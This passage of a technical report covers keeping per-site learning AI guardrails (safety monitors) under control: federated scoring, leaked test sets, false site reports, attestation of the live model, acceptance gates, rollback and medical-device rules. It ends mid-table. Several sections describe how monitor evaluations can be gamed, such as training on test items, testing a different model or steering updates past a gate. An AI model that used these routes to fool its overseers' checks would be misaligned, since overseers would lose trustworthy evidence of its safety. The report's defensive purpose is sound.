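A histogram of site detection rates avoids much of the problem. Each site adds 1 to the bin that contains its rate, so adding or removing a site changes only one count, by 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 per bin then protects everything the site reported. If 100 of the 1,000 sites catch less than half of their harmful items, the vendor sees a count of 100, give or take one or two, though the noise would hide a single failing site. The vendor won't know which sites are failing, but each site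 has its own score, so the vendor can tell every site below 50% to go back to the base guardrail.

Privacy noise is a bigger problem for small fleets. Cormode and Markov found good accuracy with 10,000 to 100,000 clients, each with one labelled example. A fleet of 200 sites with 30 harmful cases each has only 6,000 examples.

### One test set for every site

The vendor also needs each site's results on a common test set so that it can tell a weak guardrail from difficult traffic. The vendor has already labelled the test items, so the sites don't need reviewers for them.

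Local and common scores can differ because of forgetting. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for more passes through a client's data, accuracy rose on that client's examples and fell on examples drawn from all clients. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) therefore gives each client three scores: one for its own data, one for classes it has never seen and one for rare classes. It keeps each client's lowest score, then averages the lowest quarter of these across clients. By this measure, a guardrail that catches 95% of its usual harmful requests and 50% of unfamiliar attacks scores 50%.

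*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) instead uses all-to-all testing, as NVFlare's workflow does. This method needs no central test set, but it reveals each participant's model to the others. Stricker and colleagues exclude it from their study for that reason, and competing banks would probably refuse it for the same reason.

A shared test set can leak into local training without anyone cheating. If the test prompts go through the live guardrail, the system logs them like any others. A reviewer labels the ones the guardrail got wrong, and the next retraining includes them. The guardrail then scores well on prompts it has memorized. To prevent this, the vendor can have the update rule skip any prompt whose fingerprint matches a test item's, although a reworded copy would still get through.

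The vendor can check for leaks by adding fresh items of the same kind each time. If a variant catches 96% of 300 old harmful items and 84% of 300 new ones, chance can't explain the gap. The new items may be harder, so the vendor should run the base guardrail on both sets. If the base does equally well on both, the site has probably trained on the old items.

The other weakness, which has no such fix, is that a common set contains only the kinds of harm the vendor thought of. It won't test whether a monitor catches violations of a bank's rule against personalized financial advice, or a new scam aimed at one company's customers. The tumor models' failures at particular hospitals were found only because the models were tested there, on the hospitals' own scans.

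### Missing, mislabelled and false reports

Some sites won't report. Apple's system runs only on devices whose owners have opted in, and only while the devices are plugged in and idle. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions can bias the results. Stricker and colleagues point out that participants also join, leave and break down, which changes the data behind the score. A fleet's detection rate can therefore appear to rise because a site with a low rate went offline.

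The vendor can calculate how much the missing sites could change the average. Suppose 160 of 200 sites report an average detection rate of 92%. If the other 40 catch nothing, the average for all 200 is 73.6%, and if they catch everything, it is 93.6%. Neither extreme is likely, but the vendor can't narrow the range from the reports alone. Secure aggregation hides what a site sent but not whether it took part, so the vendor can follow up with the sites that didn't report.

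Labels are harder to get for guardrails than for keyboards. A phone has the correct next word as soon as its owner types it, but a site running a guardrail has to pay someone to judge requests. Apple had the same problem with speech recognition, because nobody had transcribed what its users said. It used a second model to estimate how likely each recognized word was to be right. On 3,654 requests with human transcripts, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. On users' devices, the estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled at about 13.1% with 300,000. Paulik and colleagues traced the remaining gap to recordings of only background noise, which the transcribed set excluded.

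A site could similarly have a stronger model judge its guardrail's decisions, but a judge that agrees well with the labels on one set of requests may not do so on others.

*A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes FOCUS, a method for spotting bad labels. Each client scores the shared model on its own labelled data, and the server scores the client's model on a trusted benchmark. The server combines the two results into a measure of label quality, on the reasoning that wrong labels make a good shared model score badly locally and also train a bad local model. Unusual traffic can produce the same pattern, so a poor result is a reason to check some of the labels by hand. A more direct test for guardrails is to mix requests with known labels into the reviewers' queue and count the reviewers' mistakes.

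A site might also lie, for example if its contract sets a minimum detection rate, and one false report can badly distort the total. Suppose 1,000 sites have 30 cases each and catch 90%. If another site claims to have caught 30,000 out of 30,000, the fleet's rate rises to 95%, and under secure aggregation the vendor can't see where the extra cases came from. Xu and Cormode leave manipulated histograms as an open problem, but suggest that clients attach cryptographic proofs that their numbers fall within set limits. Those proofs would stop a claim of 30,000 cases, but not a claim of 30 catches out of 30 from a site that caught 12.

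### Proving that the live guardrail took the test

A site can also report a score from the wrong model. It might test the base guardrail and report the result as its variant's, or test last month's weights by mistake. The simplest protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an auditor can compare the hashes of the tested file and the one in use.

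The hash has to cover everything that affects the verdict. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the frozen base weights and the adapter together at startup. A guardrail's hash should also cover its threshold, any written policy and any stored rules, such as LiSA's.

A site that wants to cheat can send the hash of one model and run another. Attested hardware prevents this by running the model in an enclave, a sealed part of the computer that its owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of what the enclave loaded, with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test result to live answers:

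1. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave. The owner supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the test code and data. Neither sees the other's files.
2. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that contains the score and the hashes of the weights, code and data.
3. A second enclave serves users. It loads the model only if its hash matches the published one, and it signs each answer together with the audit result.

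This also keeps the common test set secret from the site, which solves most of the leakage problem as long as the live guardrail never receives the test items.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor outside it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The 21.7-fold overhead they quote compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor.

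Testing this way is affordable. A test of 500 prompts with 200 tokens each would cost about $6 per variant, or roughly $14,000 a year for all 2,400 variants in a fleet of 200 sites. Each test would take about 15 hours, because the enclave handled fewer than two tokens a second. The last step of the procedure needs an enclave that can screen live traffic, and this one is far too slow. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Those processors couldn't yet spread one model over several chips, but this matters less for guardrails because most are small.

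Memory limits also required compressing the weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the original scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. A site that audits a compressed guardrail but runs the full one has again tested a different model from the one it uses. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves.

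Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The site first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights reach a claimed score on a public set of text. The proof shows the auditor that the claim is true without revealing anything else about the weights. But because the test text is public, the site can train on it. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for bank examiners, makes this harder by having the examiner choose at random which of the bank's committed records to use. The paper acknowledges that its current software proves that some set of weights produced the statistic but gives the examiner no independent way to check them against weights that the bank discloses separately. Speed is the other obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues say that an earlier system for proving a model's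 outputs is orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves.

A proof about committed weights also doesn't show that those weights are screening live traffic. The auditor can test this by sending requests disguised as ordinary ones at random times and asking for the signed statement for each verdict. If the statements for 59 verdicts in a row carry the hash of the tested guardrail, the auditor can be 95% confident that it handles at least 95% of such requests. The next retraining changes the hash, and the new variant needs its own test.

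## Testing and limiting the update rule

The same update rule produces every variant in a fleet, so a vendor that understands the rule may not have to test every variant. The vendor can run the rule on simulated feedback to see what kinds of guardrail it produces. The vendor can also restrict the rule so that some claims about detection hold no matter what a site teaches its guardrail.

### Simulated deployment histories

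Pacchiardi and colleagues propose building a sandbox in which many copies of a learning system each go through a different simulated deployment. For a guardrail, one such history could work like this:

1. Load the base guardrail and choose the conditions, such as the kind of traffic, the share of errors that users report and how often reviewers mislabel a request.
2. Run a month of simulated requests and collect the feedback.
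3. Apply the update rule.
4. Pause learning and measure the detection and false-positive rates on labelled items that never enter training.
5. Resume learning and repeat for the next month.

Simulated users, unlike a replayed log of mail, can react to the guardrail, so a simulated attacker can reword a request that fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want evaluators to script some histories, including attempts to corrupt the system.

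The results show which detection rates the rule can lead to and how often it leads to each. A vendor can also train a forecasting model on them, because every month of every history records a guardrail, a batch of feedback and the detection rate that followed. The vendor could use the forecasts to hold back a batch that looks dangerous or to decide which sites to test first. Forecasts shouldn't replace tests, though, since testing a guardrail costs only a few dollars.

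The 59-site calculation works for histories too. If 59 randomly generated year-long histories all stay above a floor, the vendor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of histories from the same generator would. With monthly updates, this takes 708 retrainings and 708 tests, which the vendor has to do once per update rule instead of once per site. But the claim covers only the conditions the generator includes. If no simulated user submits false feedback, the result is no evidence about sites where real users do.

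This kind of testing suits a guardrail much better than a general assistant. A guardrail outputs a label, so two error rates, broken down by type of harm, describe most of its relevant behavior. Products that retrain monthly change only 12 times a year, and an evaluator can save a copy at any point and try several continuations from it. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that evaluators can fully test a system with well-defined tasks after every learning step. They argue for simulation because such repeated testing is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. But that kind of system is also hard to simulate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an assistant's memories build on one another over months of real work, and that evaluators would struggle to produce a convincing substitute for that work before release.

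### Diverging histories and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways in which simulations could mislead. The first is that small differences may grow. In a chaotic system, a small gap δ between two copies becomes about δe^(λt) after t updates, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the gap between two guardrails' detection rates doubled with every update, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would grow to 12.8 points after seven updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three updates. Nobody has shown that guardrails behave this way, but it is worth checking because the chat models' safety varied with the random seed.

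A system may also have several stable end states, and the simulations may reach only some of them. For example, a site might receive 100 harmful requests a month, and those the guardrail blocks become training examples after reviewers confirm them. If a month produces at least 50 examples, the detection rate rises by five percentage points. Otherwise, complaints about false alarms dominate and the rate falls by five points. A guardrail that starts at 55% improves until it catches nearly everything, while one that starts at 45% declines until it catches nothing. Simulations that all start at 90% with ordinary feedback would never reach the lower state.

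One pair of diverging histories is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one bad ending proves that a bad end state exists, but no finite number of good histories can rule out either. Attackers make this problem worse because they can search for unusual inputs that push a system into states the evaluators never tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that developers can choose learning methods that avoid these problems. A contractive update rule brings copies closer together. If each update shrinks the gap between two guardrails by 20%, a ten-point gap falls below one point within 11 updates. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates, and adding circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. They acknowledge that developers would have to adopt these measures voluntarily, and that only experiments can establish whether a general-purpose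 system can avoid both problems.

Guardrail vendors can get much of the benefit of contraction simply by training each variant from the base guardrail on the last six months of feedback, instead of training it from the previous variant. Later variants then don't inherit the weights from a bad update, though the update can still affect them indirectly, because the guardrail's decisions influence which requests people review. But a rule that reliably pulls every site toward the same state will pull them all toward a bad one if the feedback is biased.

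### How small losses pass a gate

An acceptance gate tests each new variant and deploys it only if it passes. Most gates allow a small loss, because scores vary by chance and an update that fixes a serious problem may be worth a slight drop elsewhere. Suppose a gate lets the detection rate fall by up to one percentage point. If it compares each variant with the previous one, a detection rate that starts at 90% can fall to 78% after a year of monthly updates, even though every update passes. If it compares each variant with the base guardrail instead, the rate can't fall below 89%, apart from measurement error.

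Drug researchers call the gradual decline "bio-creep", because each drug in a series can be almost as good as the last while the newest is much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version passed if the evidence showed that its sensitivity (detection rate) and specificity were each at most five points below the comparison version's and that at least one was higher. In one simulation, the developer's proposals slowly got worse because each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained only 1.25 on the other, with the measure that fell alternating between proposals. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

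| The gate compares a new version with | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with only the last approved version allowed a loss of seven points. Comparing with only the original meant that once the software had improved, versions well below its best could still pass. The gate that compared each proposal with every earlier approval, and limited the expected number of bad approvals, finished within about a point of the best result in both simulations. However, it delayed improvements. When proposals improved quickly, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run, compared with 77.1% for the gate that used only the last approval.

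A gate with a small allowance needs a large test set. Suppose the base guardrail and a new variant are equally good but disagree on 6% of harmful items. The vendor needs about 150 harmful items to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the variant is no more than five points worse. If the allowance is one point, the vendor needs about 3,700, which is realistic for a common test set but not for most sites' own traffic.

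Mistakes also add up over repeated tests. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, and a site proposes 12 bad ones in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 46% when the errors are independent. Tightening each test can control this overall risk, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual guarantees require data whose distribution stays the same. In a simulation by Feng, Emerson and Simon in which the better version kept changing over time, their strict gate averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, below the 71.2% from making no updates. A site with fast-changing traffic can therefore see its detection rate fall even with a careful gate.

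### How a reused test set wears out

Keeping test items out of the training data does not fully protect a test set. Developers learn something about the items each time they see whether a variant passed, and their next attempt can use it, even unintentionally. For example, Sangfor's software agents retrain a guardrail that fails its release check, so a variant can eventually pass because it suits those particular items.

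*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who exploits this. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, learning only whether each one passed. With no correction for repeated testing, the gate approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the end, the gate indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

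The amount of damage depends on how much each test reveals. Suppose K different variants could have come up for testing, depending on the earlier results. For a test set of n harmful items, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured detection rate exceeds the true one by no more than

√((ln K + ln 20) / 2n)

for any of them. With 1,000 items and a single variant, this is 3.9 points. If developers test 12 variants in a row and hear only "pass" or "fail", up to 4,095 variants could have come up, and the margin grows to 7.5 points. If they see the exact score each time, it grows to about 20 points. These are worst cases, but they show why a gate should report as little as possible.

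Reporting only pass or fail still leaves the problem of setting a fair pass mark. The simplest correction divides the allowed error equally among all the variants that could have come up, but this makes the test so strict that it rejects many good updates. Methods by Feng, Pennello and colleagues account for the similarity between successive versions and, after each approval, pass unused error allowance on to later tests. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial updates and 800 test cases, the simple correction approved an average of two updates, while their best method approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to specify an updating procedure in advance, which guardrail vendors with an automated update rule already have.

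A vendor can also limit how many times it uses a test set before replacing it. Failed attempts should count toward the limit, since they reveal information too.

### Rollback and expiry dates

Some bad variants will pass the gate, so the vendor also needs to limit how long they run. Rollback replaces a variant with an earlier version once someone discovers a problem. An expiry date does this automatically unless the variant passes a new test in time. Expiry works even when a site stops reporting or nobody notices a problem.

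The harm from a bad variant is at most the number of harmful requests per day, times the fall in detection rate, times the number of days it runs. At a site with 1,000 harmful requests a month, a fall from 90% to 60% lets through about ten more a day. A 30-day expiry limits the total to about 300, and a seven-day expiry to about 70, if the renewal test catches the problem. If the test has an 80% chance of catching it, one bad variant in five runs for another full term.

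Removing an adapter is an easy way to roll back an update, but the site also has to restore the old threshold and any stored rules. It must deal with the feedback that caused the problem too, or the next retraining will reproduce it.

Returning to the base guardrail isn't always safe. IBM's self-harm detector caught 36% of self-harm items in chatbot logs before retraining and 93% afterward, so an automatic return to the original would have undone most of its protection. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues more generally that freezing an AI system that learns from rewards isn't a safe alternative to learning, because a fixed system gets worse as the world changes around it. It still recommends continual testing and a fallback version for when the learner behaves unexpectedly. The argument applies only where operators can trust the feedback the system receives, and guardrails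 mostly lack such feedback because few people report misses. A sensible fallback is the most recent variant that passes tests on current traffic, with the base guardrail as the last resort.

An approval's expiry date should apply only to a particular variant, and a new variant shouldn't inherit the time left on its predecessor's approval. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code suggestion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and goes from one deployment to the next in 1.5 to 2 hours. A site that updated its monitor at that speed would go through at least 360 versions in a 30-day approval term.

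### A fixed floor

A vendor can guarantee a minimum level of detection without testing any variants by running the base guardrail alongside each one and blocking a request if either flags it. Let B mean that the base guardrail flags an item and V that the variant does. The combination flags everything the base flags, so

P(B or V | harmful) ≥ P(B | harmful).

Its detection rate therefore can't be lower than the base guardrail's on the same traffic. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than the variant's. For harmless items,

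P(B or V | harmless) = P(B | harmless) + P(V | harmless) − P(B and V | harmless).

The last term can't be negative, so the false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates.

The proof does not depend on how the variant learned, so it holds even after one-sided complaints, a failed training run or a deliberate attack on the feedback. In the earlier example of a site tested both ways, the base guardrail caught 92% of the common test set and 70% of the site's own harmful traffic, while the variant caught 85% and 90%. The combination would catch at least 92% of the test set and 90% of the site's harmful traffic.

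The floor also simplifies measurement. If every site has one, the fleet's average detection rate is at least the base guardrail's average on the same requests. The vendor can then test one fixed model on many kinds of traffic instead of testing thousands of variants.

The condition "on the same traffic" matters because the floor doesn't preserve the release score. With IBM's original detector as the floor, the guarantee on chatbot logs would be 36%, even though the detector caught 96% on Reddit posts. The floor also weakens as attackers find requests that the base guardrail misses, so the vendor has to update the base from time to time and fully test each new version against the old one.

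Running two guardrails roughly doubles the computation. Sites with adapters don't need a second copy of the weights, since the server can process each request once with the adapter and once without it.

### The price in false alarms

Customers mostly retrain a guardrail to stop it from blocking harmless requests, and a fixed floor prevents that. If the base guardrail blocks a question about a bank's security protections, for example, feedback can't unblock it. Suppose the base flags 3% of a site's 99,000 harmless requests a month, and local learning without the floor would cut this to 0.5%. The floor would keep false alarms at 2,970 or more a month instead of letting them fall to 495.

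One compromise is to raise the base guardrail's threshold when it serves as the floor, so that it blocks only the requests it scores as most likely to be harmful. The figures below assume that the base guardrail normally catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 3% of harmless ones, and that the variant flags 0.5% of harmless ones. They also assume that the guardrail's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

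| Harmless requests the floor flags | Guaranteed detection | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 0.6% |

Another option is to keep the floor only for the gravest harms, such as instructions for making weapons, and leave everything else to local learning. This fits with having a core of requests that every site's policy forbids. If 0.2 percentage points of the base guardrail's 3% false-positive rate come from those categories, the combined false-positive rate is at most 0.7%.

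The guarantee then depends on the base guardrail categorizing requests correctly. It might flag 95% of weapons requests, but label 85% as weapons and 10% as ordinary violence. The floor would guarantee only 85%, because a site could learn to allow the requests labeled as violence. The vendor can avoid this by also applying the floor to any category that weapons requests are often mislabeled as, but this would cause more false alarms.

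Some customers, such as a toxicology laboratory whose staff routinely ask about poisons, will have good reason to object even to a narrow floor. The vendor could exempt the laboratory, but would then have to leave that site out of the guarantee. For most other customers, a floor limited to grave harms is probably worth having, because missing one of those requests can do far more damage than blocking a few harmless ones. The floor does not prevent a gradual loss of detection for fraud, harassment or the customer's own rules, so those still need gates and tests.

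### Can a distance serve as the limit?

Fazl Barez proposes several controls for systems that keep learning in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers would log what a system learned from deployment, keep the parts responsible for safe behavior separate from those that learn, and let regulators monitor the system continuously. A drift bound would require the system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and crossing it would trigger a new evaluation. Barez also wants evaluators to state how long their evaluations remain valid. He acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

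Logging is the easiest of these measures to apply to guardrails. If the vendor records each variant's starting weights, feedback and update rule version, it can find the labels behind a bad update and retrain without them. But logs can't prevent the damage, and a customer may refuse to share the requests they contain.

Barez notes that ordinary training has no barrier between the weights that make a model safe and the rest. Even an adapter doesn't provide one, because it can still change the verdict on any request. The fixed floor does provide a barrier, because the part that learns can't overrule the base guardrail's decision.

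It is hard to choose which distance a drift bound should limit. Among three fine-tuned guardrails, WildGuard's activations moved the least, but it still lost most of its refusals, so a limit on that movement wouldn't have protected it. The gap between average activations for harmful and harmless inputs didn't predict the change in refusals either. Hossain and colleagues found that this gap shrank by 28% in WildGuard and 19% in Llama Guard, but refusals fell in WildGuard and rose in Llama Guard. Barez hopes that researchers will eventually identify the internal mechanisms behind refusals and check that they survive each update, but says that the tools for this don't exist yet.

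Limits on the weights can work if they are calculated from how the weights affect the output. *Provably Safe Model Updates* gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. For every item in a labelled test set, it calculates the worst output that any combination of weights within those limits could produce. It widens the limits as far as it can while keeping worst-case accuracy above a chosen level. If training pushes a weight past its limit, the software moves it back. Accuracy on traffic like the test set is then guaranteed to stay above the chosen level, whatever the feedback or training method.

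For a guardrail, the calculation would have to use detection instead of accuracy. The main obstacle is size, because the worst-case estimates get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers may be allowed almost no change. The paper's hate-speech experiments used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from text. A guardrail vendor could similarly freeze the language model and let sites retrain only a small classifier on top of it, but this would limit how much each site's guardrail could learn.

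Disagreement with the base guardrail is a more practical measure of distance. A variant's detection rate can fall below the base's only if the variant passes harmful requests that the base would have blocked. Suppose a site finds 2,500 requests in a month that the base would have blocked and the variant passed, and reviewers have confirmed 800 harmful requests among those the variant blocked. The count of 2,500 alone gives only a loose bound, because if all of them were harmful, the variant's detection rate could be as much as 76 points below the base's. But if reviewers check a random 500 of them and find ten harmful, the site can be 95% confident that the full 2,500 contain no more than about 85. With 85, the site would have received at least 885 harmful requests, so the variant's detection rate would be at most 85/885, or 9.6 points, below the base's. This requires running the base on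 the site's traffic, as a fixed floor does, but the customer keeps the reduction in false alarms.

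## What regulators and auditors ask of systems that differ by site

A vendor that tests and limits its update rule still has to convince outsiders that the limits work. Medical device regulators have the most detailed rules for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. If the same rule applied to guardrails, a fleet of 200 sites that each retrained monthly could need 2,400 applications a year.

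### Approving changes in advance

In 2022 Congress let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer specifies the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without applying again. Plans are optional, and FDA's advice on writing them isn't binding. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

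- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device must reach. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and states whether software or a person will apply them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
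- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The protocol covers several problems with acceptance gates. FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Manufacturers should also explain how they will limit what developers learn about a test set through repeated use, how they will keep malicious data out, and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. A version that fails its test shouldn't go live, but the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. An auditor should ask how often the manufacturer retests, because each extra attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass.

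One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the main difficulty with guardrail feedback. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer's plan requires the retrained version to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate and a sensitivity no more than a fixed margin below the original device's. A version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals without a new application.

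A guardrail vendor could adopt the same rule for wrongly blocked requests, with a margin of, say, five points below the base guardrail's detection rate. If each test uses about 150 harmful items, checking 200 sites on their own traffic would take about 30,000 labelled items per round, while a common test set could use the same 150 at every site.

In a second version of FDA's example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it or specify how to test it. A guardrail vendor should be equally careful about claiming that local learning lets its product catch a new kind of attack.

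### Changes at one clinic

The FDA distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local changes, which differ by clinic or patient. A plan for local changes should describe the local factors or conditions that justify them. The labelling should describe the version the user has, including any site-specific modifications. By that standard, a guardrail customer should get results for its own variant, not only the base guardrail's release score.

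The guidance gives the example of a local change to software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer has more data on patients with a particular condition and wants to retrain the model to suit individual sites. The plan sets a target for how much the volume of air per breath and per minute may vary. The manufacturer retrains the model and uses the plan's criteria to check the new model's recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events. It can then update the labelling and install the new model only at the sites where it applies, all without a new application.

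In a variation on FDA's example, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. It then needs a new application, even though its plan listed the modification. The same principle would affect many guardrail sites. If a bank replaces its expert reviewers with a cheaper model, or rewrites its policy, its new labels mean something different and its detection rate is no longer comparable with last month's.

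The ventilator example leaves unclear whether each site must pass separately or the manufacturer can pool the results. The difference matters for a fleet because a pooled result can pass while one site fails badly. FDA asks manufacturers how they will choose a sample size but doesn't set one.

Regulators in other countries are still deciding whether to allow local changes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, publishes common principles. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) covers local changes, but warns that some jurisdictions may not allow them and that regulators may find site-specific plans hard to review at first. The document suggests that manufacturers describe how they will deploy, monitor, verify and document such changes.

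IMDRF also advises considering carefully how global and local changes interact. When a guardrail vendor ships a new base model, for example, none of the existing adapters have been tested with it. One global update to a fleet of 200 sites that each have their own adapter therefore creates 200 new variants to test.

China is stricter. Its regulator doesn't allow a device to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. When a manufacturer retrains a device on new data, the update needs a new submission if its performance is statistically significantly different from that of the last registered version. With small samples, this test can miss a real change in performance. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 84% wouldn't be significant with 100 harmful cases in each of two separate samples, but it would be with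 1,000 in each.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the new route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 of 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan (5.4%). According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, only 72% of the public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the arrangements for notifying users and the impact assessment.

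No one seems to have published a count of how many plans allow local changes, so it isn't clear whether any authorized device yet learns separately at each clinic under such a plan. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that manufacturers generally lock their devices once they are on the market.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has updated the device under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, within a set margin. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. The equivalent for a guardrail is to keep all of one user's requests in the same set, because an attacker's reworded attempts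 are often near copies of each other.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed the public summaries for 34 devices with such plans. The summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness and gave little information about continuous monitoring or about how much drift would trigger retraining. The review recommends that the FDA require standard reporting of these controls before it approves a plan. The scores cover only the public summaries, and the confidential plans may be more thorough.

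A more basic criticism is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies for approval. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. This is less of a problem for guardrails than it seems, because a vendor can describe the procedure that will turn users' disputes into weights without predicting which requests they will dispute. A regulator could approve that procedure, but the plan still wouldn't cover a new category of harm that a site wanted to add.

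Reports of individual incidents can't replace planned testing. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. A guardrail whose detection rate slipped from 90% to 80% over a year might likewise never produce an incident that anyone would report.

### The EU's rules on continued learning

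The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. A provider is the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes an exception for changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. A system that keeps learning can therefore stay on the market without repeated assessments as long as it changes only in the ways the provider described.

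The Act leaves open how precise that description must be. A provider might write that each customer will retrain monthly and that detection will stay above 85% on a common test set. It might also have to list the types of feedback, the training method and the categories of harm. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, criticize the Act for not clearly defining a substantial change and for being less specific than the FDA about which updates are acceptable. The Act does require the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that both US and EU rules call for manufacturers to describe how they will collect data and retrain, and to monitor quality in real use.

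Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Guardrails that learn from complaints have this weakness, and reviewing a random sample of the requests they passed would be an obvious way to reduce it.

Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyze data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Customers hold much of that data, and federated evaluation would let a provider analyze it without collecting their logs. However, a fleet-wide average could satisfy a lenient reading of the article while hiding a site where the monitor has failed.

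Under Article 25, a customer becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a hospital retrains a high-risk system with the vendor's own tool, within limits that the vendor documented in advance, the vendor should remain the provider. If the hospital switches off the acceptance gate and trains the system with its own software, the hospital probably becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties. If 200 customers did this, there would be 200 providers, and none would be responsible for measuring the whole fleet.

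Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so vendors should check both dates against the amended text.

### Which guardrails these rules cover

Most guardrails fall outside both sets of rules. FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which excludes the guardrail on a bank's chatbot. If a clinical chatbot were itself a medical device, FDA would presumably review its guardrail too. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026, so there is no precedent to follow. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterward.

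In the EU, the answer depends on what the guardrail protects:

| Guardrail | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
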